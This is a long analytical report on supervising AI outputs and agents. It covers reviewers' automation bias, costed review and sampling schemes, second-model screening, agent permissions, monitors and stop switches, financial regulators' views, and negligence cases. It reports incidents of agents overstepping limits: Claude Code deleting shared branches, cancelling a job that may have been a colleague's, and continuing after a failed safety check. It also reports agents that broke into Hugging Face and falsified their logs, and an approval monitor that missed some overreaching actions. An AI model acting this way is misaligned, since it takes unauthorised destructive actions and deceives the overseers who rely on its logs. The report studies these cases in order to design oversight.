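| Who has owned the debt since | 9 | 56% | 56% |

Students with the model judged requirements 4.9 percentage points more accurately and were about a quarter faster. The two decreases in the table amount to one or two cases each, so they may be due to chance. The variation between rows matters more to a supervisor, because an average detection rate can hide a kind of error that reviewers miss half the time. Here, the same reviewers on the same day caught nine in ten defects of one kind and just over half of another.

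The students were new to the task and used the model for only a few hours. Court staff who rely on it for a year might check its links less and less. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the tool permanently.

### Where review works well

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In some settings the results are much better than in the experiments above.

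In the randomised trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model trained on pathology images. The model's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. By the trial's strict definition, a pathologist did harm by adopting the model's error in 12 of those 120. That is a reassuring 0.2 per cent of all readings for patients, but 10 per cent of the readings in which the model was wrong. A hospital that switched to a less accurate model would need to know the second figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases.

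Cardiologists also did well with a language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, mostly mild, in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical model. They identified most of the hallucinations, and assessments they made with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. But the 6.5 per cent is the cardiologists' own count, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

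Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This doesn't establish how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

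### What helps reviewers

A common suggestion is to make reviewers judge the case before they see the model's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises evidence that this reduces overreliance but takes people more effort. It also summarises evidence that people rely on a model more when checking it takes more work, so reviewers are likely to be least careful with the outputs that are hardest to check.

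*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, complicates the advice. In the trial, 70 American clinicians used a version of GPT-4 on written cases. They scored 85 per cent when the model gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave theirs first.

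Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the model scored nearly 90 per cent on its own, so deferring to it usually helped. Their result concerns overall accuracy rather than how to catch occasional errors. They also found that clinicians' opinions could influence the model's. When clinicians entered their own diagnoses first, the model's supposedly independent list included all of them in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. An institution that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the reviewer write down an opinion without showing it to the model.

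Payment and feedback made people much better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

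Reviewers at work seldom get feedback like this, because nobody knows straight away which outputs were wrong. A supervisor can provide some by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes software that intercepts a model's correct answer and shows programming students a version with a small bug. These experiments don't make clear how much planted errors would improve review in an office, but a supervisor could at least use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 46 to 74 per cent. The planted errors should resemble ones the model has made, and someone has to make sure that none reaches a customer.

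The case for lighter workloads is plausible, but the experiments only partly support it. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 52 to 39 per cent, yet people followed its wrong answers about as often as before. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure didn't show automation bias more often, but they gave the model's advice more weight.

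Staff at the court that Worledge and colleagues studied have as little as four minutes to review a file, and files average 55 pages. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had major defects that should have prevented a judgment. Law students working without the model rejected 79 per cent of the cases with such defects. The students had ten minutes and a checklist, and knew they were being studied, so extra time explains only part of the difference, but no court should expect four minutes to be enough for 55 pages.

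### A monthly review budget

Suppose an insurer's model drafts 10,000 letters a month and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain a serious error. A check takes four minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so each check costs $4. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the letters they read. Checking every letter would take 667 hours, cost $40,000 and catch 120 errors, or $333 per error caught. The other 80 errors would reach customers even though a human had read every letter.

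Now suppose the insurer can identify a riskier quarter of the letters, perhaps those that refuse a claim or state a sum of money, and that this quarter contains 70 per cent of the errors.

| Letters checked | Errors present | Errors caught | Cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 120 | $40,000 | $333 |
| Riskiest 2,500 | 140 | 84 | $10,000 | $119 |
| Remaining 7,500 | 60 | 36 | $30,000 | $833 |

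The last column follows from a simple formula. If a check costs c, a share e of the letters contain errors, and reviewers catch a share d of those, then

cost per error caught = c ÷ (e × d)

In the riskiest quarter e is 5.6 per cent, and in the rest it is 0.8 per cent. The reviewers are equally good in both groups, but they have to read seven times as many letters in the second group to find each error.

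The insurer should review the remaining 7,500 letters only if an average error in them costs more than $833, the cost of catching each one. If an average error costs $500, checking only the riskiest quarter prevents $42,000 in losses for $10,000, a gain of $32,000. Reviewing every letter prevents $60,000 in losses for $40,000, a gain of only $20,000, even though the average cost of catching an error, $333, is still below $500.

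Spending longer on the risky letters may be better than reading more of the safe ones. If spending eight minutes on each letter instead of four raised the detection rate from 60 to 85 per cent, reviewers would catch 119 of the 140 errors in the riskiest quarter for $20,000. Catching the extra 35 errors would cost $286 each. Reading all the other letters instead would catch only slightly more additional errors, for three times the extra money. The insurer could plant errors to test whether the longer check works that well.

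Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians distrusted some correct outputs and trusted some incorrect ones. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly changed just 1 per cent of the correct letters, full review would add 98 errors while removing 120. Checking only the riskiest quarter would add 24 and remove 84. A supervisor should therefore record what reviewers change and have someone else check a sample of the changes.

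### Why a random sample is still necessary

An insurer that reads only the letters it ranks as riskiest won't see errors in the rest. The ranking may have been wrong from the start, or become wrong when the supplier updated the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. A GPT-4o release from mid-2024 got 1.2 per cent of its case citations wrong in the most obvious ways, while the later GPT-5.1 got 6.6 per cent wrong. A law firm that assumed newer models make fewer errors would have relaxed its checks when these errors were more common.

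The remedy is to check some letters chosen at random from the whole month's output, including the supposedly safe ones. Suppose reviewers check 300 and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p and they never miss an error, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of checks.)

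But these reviewers catch only 60 per cent of errors. The chance that a check reveals an error is 0.6p, and the upper limit becomes

1% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7%

For 10,000 letters, that difference raises the upper limit from 100 errors to about 170. An insurer that reported a limit of 100 would be assuming that its reviewers catch every error.

Reviewers can also find no errors in a sample by chance. In the safer group, where 0.8 per cent of letters contain errors, reviewers who checked 300 at random would find none about 24 per cent of the time. To reduce that chance, the insurer could pool several months of samples, as long as the model and the work hadn't changed, or check the sampled letters more thoroughly than the others. Spending twenty minutes on each of 300 letters would cost $6,000.

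Another method is to give the same randomly chosen letters to two reviewers who don't see each other's work. Suppose they read 1,000 letters, the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60 per cent. The estimated total is then 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors, four of which neither reviewer found. This method doesn't require planting errors, but it assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no more likely to be missed by the other. If neither knows that a certain clause is illegal, both will pass every letter that contains it, and the estimate will be too low.

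### What the sums leave out

An average cost per error is a poor guide to disasters. Suppose one letter in 100,000 wrongly cancels a policy shortly before a fire and costs someone $5 million. The expected loss is $50 a letter, so a $4 check that catches 60 per cent of such errors is worth making on every letter. If the true rate is one in ten million, the same check saves an average of 30 cents a letter, which is too little to justify it on this basis. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the insurer would need to check about 300,000 letters perfectly and find no such error. That is two and a half years of letters, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before then.

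Better sampling can't solve this problem, but the insurer can usually tell which letters could cause a disaster. It can have reviewers check every cancellation, even if the model rarely gets one wrong, and rank the other letters by probable loss as well as the chance of an error.

The calculation also changes when errors share a cause. A detection rate of 60 per cent might mean that reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of noticing each error. It might instead mean that they notice every error of some kinds and none of others, in which case hiring more reviewers like them would catch no more errors. A shared cause can also help. If the 60 errors in the safer letters all come from the model misreading one date format, a reviewer who catches one and reports the fault, instead of just correcting the letter, lets the insurer search for the others and fix them together. Catching that one error is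 then worth far more than the cost of the error itself.

The sums also depend on whose losses the insurer counts. Hand's formula includes losses to other people, but those losses appear in the insurer's accounts only if the customers complain or sue. At the court in the default judgment study, most people who lose wages because of a faulty judgment never took part in the case. The court hears little from them, so it could easily conclude that its four-minute review was working. A regulator should therefore ask how a deployer priced its errors, and whether the price includes harm to people who can't easily complain.

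### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read all 10,000 letters for a small fraction of what human reviewers cost, and the best models now catch many planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several models on astrophysics papers with 177 planted errors and machine learning papers with 180. The best systems, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtlest errors. But two open-weight models tuned for reviewing papers caught under 5 per cent, even of blatant errors. An insurer therefore can't assume that a product sold as a reviewer will catch anything, and has to test it by planting errors.

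Models also do tedious work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed models' reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the models had read the papers' computer code, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. Some of the scientists then used another model, Claude Code, to check whether the models' criticism was right, so parts of the human assessment also relied on a model.

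How well a model catches errors in legal citations depends on the kind of error. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022 and added a set of model-written summaries of court decisions. An agent built on GPT-5, with access to a legal database, caught 84 per cent of the errors. It found 95 per cent of the altered quotations and 83 per cent of the misdescribed rulings, but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. It missed some errors because it had limited access to published judgments and page numbers, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix.

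The agent also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55 per cent. With a detection rate of 84 per cent, this implies that only about four warnings in ten were correct. About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' data contained errors, compared with only 2 per cent of the insurer's letters. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings, so a model that seems tolerable on a test can produce more false alarms than a real office can handle.

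*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools. In May 2026, however, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and only one survived the maintainers' review. Checking each report by hand is easy when there are only five, but it would be hard with 500.

Reviewing models also miss errors they have no way of knowing about. In a small experiment reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook programming bugs every time. When code broke only an industry convention, such as how to calculate part of a year's insurance premium, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the bug. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving the reviewing model its written rules. Asking a model to look again in a new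 conversation seems to add little. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model caught 48 per cent of factual errors this way and 50 per cent in the original conversation. Neither approach caught more than 18 per cent of errors that depended on context.

Two models may also make the same mistake, particularly if they come from the same developer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a model's verdicts on answers to surgical patients' questions were close to physicians' verdicts, but it warns of correlated errors and of models' tendency to favour their own output. It suggests using such a judge to screen cases and decide which ones people should review first.

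A randomised trial supports that use. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, half of it deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings of the advice by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The interval also includes gains too small to matter.

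Screening letters with a second model could work better for the insurer than checking the riskiest quarter, which caught 84 errors for $10,000. Suppose the model flags 80 per cent of the bad letters and 10 per cent of the good ones, or 160 letters with errors and 980 without. Reviewers could read all 1,140 for $4,560 and, at their usual catch rate of 60 per cent, find 96 errors. Each error caught would cost under $50, plus the cost of running the model.

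The 60 per cent may not hold, though. Reviewers who know that a letter has been flagged may look harder at it, or they may get used to false alarms and approve most flagged letters. They may also stop worrying about the 8,860 letters that the second model passed, 40 of which contain errors. So the insurer should take part of its random sample from those letters and give them to reviewers without revealing that the model passed them.

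## Supervising agents that act without approval of each step

An insurer can hold a letter until somebody reads it, but an agent that issues refunds or changes records does most of its work between human decisions. Suppose a shop's agent handles 600 refund requests a day and takes 30 steps on each, such as looking up the order and reading the returns policy. Checking every step for 20 seconds would take staff 100 hours a day. Skipping the checks is also risky. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error, about 3 per cent of requests, or 18 a day, will contain at least one.

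An agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone reads about the first one, and nobody can recall a sent email. If the agent enlists other agents, the shop may depend on systems it never chose or tested.

Reed and colleagues call the user's power to set the goal "goal autonomy" and the agent's freedom to choose the means "solution autonomy". Employees often have solution autonomy too, but Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable. An agent may confuse correlation with causation, or take risks its user wouldn't, and the user can't easily identify the difference. It may also put the user's aims ahead of the customer's. A shop that sees only how many requests were closed won't know whether the agent closed them by refusing people who were owed money.

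### Learning from earlier failures

A regulator normally investigates a breach, finds the cause and warns the rest of the industry. This is much less useful if, as Reed and colleagues argue, one breach by an agent reveals little about the next. They therefore want supervisors to monitor agents as they run, with real-time access to logs and test results.

Evidence from a programming agent suggests that some lessons carry over. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which its agent, Claude Code, went further than its user intended. One user asked it to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and it began deleting the shared copies. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In a third case, it continued after a safety check failed.

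In these incidents, the agent understood the general goal, met a gap or an obstacle, and took a drastic step that nobody had authorised. Anyone who had read the log could have required it to confirm the target before deleting anything, even though nobody could have predicted which job it would try to cancel next. Anthropic has written more than 20 default rules about what to block, grouped by the kind of damage an action could do.

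The log contains only incidents that somebody noticed, all from one company's agent, and a new model may fail in new ways. Reed and colleagues are therefore right that one breach is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail, or to how another company's agent will behave. Supervisors can still learn from the log which kinds of action go wrong, and in what circumstances. After an incident, they should ask which permission made it possible as well as why the agent did it. They can usually answer the first question from the records, but the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

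### Permissions and approvals

A deployer has to decide what the agent may touch, which actions need approval, what to log, who monitors it and who can stop it. Permissions should come first because they work even when nobody is watching. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Traditional access control covers only the first. A shop's agent, for example, may need to read a customer's address but have no reason to change it.

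Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions can't be sufficient, and that firms must use technical means to restrict what it can do. These restrictions make the agent less useful and take work to maintain. Anthropic found that running an agent in a closed environment is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability.

For actions within an agent's permissions, the deployer can require approval beforehand, have someone supervise the work as it happens, or review only the exceptions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects retail finance to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, while actions that involve large sums or matter a lot to a customer would get stronger controls.

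The argument against asking for approval too often is that people stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of them. Most of the proposed actions may have been fine, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A supervisor could plant some bad requests to test whether users catch them.

Anthropic offers a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions. In tests it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone too far. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic recommends it for people who would otherwise let an agent act without any approval, not as a replacement for careful human review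 where the stakes are high. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person. Other deployers could copy that rule, because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions needs human attention even if every refusal was correct.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public data. It covers Claude Code sessions and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

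| | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, by experience | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts, by experience | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Customers' agents: actions with some human involvement, by complexity of the task | 87% (simplest) | 67% (complex) |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how users supervise the agent. On this reading, new users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

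That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises how little the interruption rate rises, and even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption.

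Most turns need little watching because they are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns are changing faster. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The study counts interruptions but not the errors that users missed, so it can't establish whether experienced users supervise well. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The third row of the table is more worrying, because human involvement falls as the work becomes more complex. The real figures may be lower still, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

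Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps, but a supervisor can't rely on it. For example, the agent that tried to cancel the job with the most similar name didn't ask which job the user meant.

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company sells agents, so it benefits from rules that restrict them less. Its data still support a compromise in which people approve only irreversible actions. These appeared to make up only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample, so people would get few requests. The proportion could be much higher in a bank or a hospital, since almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where people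 can usually test work and undo it.

### Logs, watchers and the power to stop

A useful log links each action to the data the agent used, the decision it made and the effect. Darapaneni and colleagues would also add an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The deployer has to keep this log, because the developer often can't reconstruct it. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. The log must also be stored where the agent can't edit it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of theirs.

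Nobody can read such a log as fast as it grows. Reed and colleagues think real-time oversight is only really possible through automation, and Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools to detect problems across many firms at once. Within a firm, software can track figures such as refunds per hour or the share of requests refused, and alert a person when one changes sharply. That person needs enough time and information to investigate.

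How much damage an agent does before someone stops it depends on three quantities:

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

OpenAI's ability to halt a job within 35 seconds reduces only the last of these times. If nobody notices the problem for two days, a faster switch makes almost no difference, and the money would be better spent on alarms. When an alarm sounds, whoever is watching should be able to stop the agent without a manager's permission. The EU's duty to suspend a high-risk system that presents a risk, for instance, would have little effect if the only person authorised to suspend it were unavailable. The stop should cut off the agent's access to other systems, so that it works whatever the agent does next. Stopping the agent also leaves customers waiting and tasks half finished, so staff need a list of those tasks.

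Stopping one firm's agent may not be enough in a financial market. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify market swings. Breeden raises the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across the market. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

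### Financial regulators on the human in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves or checks what a system does before it takes effect. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than this kind of check. According to the article, regulators called human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for generative AI and said that firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

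Breeden went further in June, saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic, and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Reuters treated this as a potential change of position, noting that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, 2026). Firms had raised the same difficulty with the Bank in late 2025. Several participants at its roundtables wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, but most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI (Bank of England, 2026).

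Banks save money if regulators expect less human review, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority, by contrast, has been meeting national authorities to ensure that human bankers adequately oversee the processes they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office work. In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists agents that act without human approval, or beyond their intended authority, among the risks for brokerages. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, track what agents do and restrict their actions.

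These positions differ less than they seem to. A person can't approve 18,000 steps a day but can approve the few that move large sums. Making an executive accountable gives that executive a reason to put those checks in place. It doesn't itself catch errors, so a bank that dismissed its reviewers and named an accountable executive instead would be less safe.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives at financial firms personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. Mills describes five roles for the human as an agent gains autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The regime works well for the first three, in which people still make the decisions. It is harder to apply when the person only approves what the AI has prepared. When the person only observes, the executive is still accountable but will find it hard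 to show meaningful human control.

Critics reply that accountability without control punishes people for what they could not prevent. A bank executive does not control the supplier's model or its updates. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that responsibility is coherent only if the same party has both knowledge and control. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers that the regime does not fully resolve cases where an autonomous tool behaves unreasonably. Mills accepts that executives remain accountable even when they do not directly control some of a model's behaviour.

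The reply is a convincing argument against blaming an executive for every bad action by an agent. It is a weaker argument against holding the executive responsible for deciding to use the agent, for its permissions and approval points, and for how quickly staff can stop it, because the executive controls those. Regulators can also help firms get some control over suppliers. The FCA's outsourcing rules require firms to ensure that a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service and gives access to relevant data and premises. Outsourcing suppliers responded by offering financial firms special terms, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist making similar promises about behaviour they can't predict.

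Firms asked the Mills Review for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime itself will not change, but the FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. These examples would be most useful if they covered permissions, approval points, logs, monitoring and stops, so that executives knew in advance which decisions they would have to defend.

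### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose the shop with 600 refund requests a day builds its agent on Heron. The agent can read orders, delivery records and the returns policy. It can refund only the card used for the order, and never more than the customer paid. It can't change customers' details or edit the policy. The payment system enforces all these limits, so they don't depend on Heron following its instructions.

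The agent can refund up to £100 per order without approval. That covers 540 of the 600 daily requests, and these average £30. The limit applies to the whole order because otherwise the agent could settle a £300 claim in three £100 payments without anyone seeing it. Staff decide the other 60 requests, which takes five hours a day at five minutes each. Reviewing all 600 would take 50 hours.

A limit on the size of each payment isn't enough. If a faulty update at 2 a.m. made the agent treat thousands of old orders as open claims and pay one every two seconds, at up to £100 each, the shop could lose up to £180,000 an hour. If staff discovered the fault when they arrived at eight, the shop could have lost more than £1 million without any single payment exceeding £100.

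The shop therefore also limits the number of refunds. The agent issues about 45 refunds on a normal hour of trading, so the payment system cuts it off at 90 in any hour, or £20,000 in a day, and alerts the person on call. That night, the limit would stop the agent after three minutes, with a loss of at most £9,000. If the system also held each payment for a few hours, staff could cancel most of those refunds too. Few customers would notice the delay, because card refunds often take days to arrive.

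These limits don't catch a slow fault. If the agent wrongly grants one refund in 20 at its normal pace, the shop loses about £810 a day without triggering an alarm. Staff therefore check 30 randomly chosen refunds a day. If they recognise 60 per cent of the wrong refunds they check, they have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day, and about 94 per cent within three days.

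All of these limits protect the shop's money. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the totals look better than usual and only the customers lose. The shop should also check a random sample of refusals and let any refused customer ask for a person to decide. It shouldn't judge the agent by how few refunds it pays.

Any supervisor on shift can cut off the agent's payments at once. Restarting them takes longer, because someone must first find out what went wrong and the head of customer service must agree. She also sets the limits and is responsible for them. Before a holiday sale she expects 200 genuine refunds an hour, enough for the usual limit to stop the agent every morning. She raises the hourly limit to 250 for four days, with a higher daily total, and records why. This increases the most the shop can lose in an hour from £9,000 to £25,000, so she has someone watch the agent overnight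 and sets the higher limits to expire automatically when the sale ends.

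## Judging supervision after something has gone wrong

If the shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds for a month and the customers sue, a judge will have to decide whether the shop supervised it with reasonable care. The claim will often be in negligence. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) says the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, that it acted unreasonably, that this caused the harm, and that the claimant was actually injured. To decide whether the shop acted unreasonably, the judge has to work out what the shop could have foreseen, which precautions were available and which it took. A regulator enforcing an outcome duty will probably ask the same questions when it sets the penalty.

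### Two wrong answers in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference between the full and reduced fares.

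In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator found that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. The adjudicator also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's answer, because customers have no reason to check one page of a site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare.

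The adjudicator dealt with the airline's precautions in one short paragraph, without considering how often the chatbot was wrong or what a check would have cost. Air Canada had provided no evidence on either point. It also hadn't explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. In an email to colleagues headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind other courts, but it is a good indication of what happens to a deployer that goes to a hearing without evidence about its precautions.

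In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the journalist had soon realised that the story was false, and Walters had suffered no loss. On negligence, OpenAI had presented evidence of its work to reduce false answers and its warnings to users, while Walters had no evidence that it fell short of what a careful developer would do. Walters argued that releasing a model known to invent things was careless. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

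### What the defendant could have known

A defendant may argue that nobody could have predicted the particular error. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reached its answer. If so, a deployer could improve its defence by choosing a model it doesn't understand.

The Dutch tax authority made a similar argument when it blamed its discriminatory fraud scores on a poorly understood model. The data protection authority replied that an organisation takes on responsibility for a decision-making system when it deploys the system and uses its output, and Reed and colleagues report that a parliamentary inquiry took the same view. A judge in a negligence case could use similar reasoning, although no court was applying negligence law there. Officials who don't understand a model can still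 foresee that it will wrongly accuse someone, so they have to explain why they let it affect people's debts without an adequate check.

It is harder to decide what a developer should foresee about its users. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the shooter had opened another. Victims, families and the province are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence. The province says OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about chats staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

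No court has yet ruled on that allegation. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if staff did flag the chats.

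The second half is an obstacle for the plaintiffs. American courts generally don't require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, though its users' conversations may be just as revealing. A judge who extends the duty will also have to consider how many harmless people a cautious company would report.

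Most other claims over chatbot harm have ended without a ruling on whether the company was liable. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records up to 25 October 2026, found no decision holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The main ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit against the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. The parties settled, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in October 2026, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy. That month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Judges have not yet decided what reasonable care requires of a chatbot company.

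### Would the missing check have helped?

A careless defendant pays only for harm its carelessness caused. In the barge case, the missing attendant could have prevented the sinking but not the collision. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to show that a report to the police in 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting about eight months later.

When a deployer has skipped human review, proof of causation depends on how often that review catches the kind of error that occurred. In most civil cases the claimant has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Suppose the review catches 40 per cent of errors like the one that harmed the claimant. It would probably have missed this one too, so the claimant gets nothing. If it catches 60 per cent, it would probably have caught the error, and the claimant recovers the whole loss.

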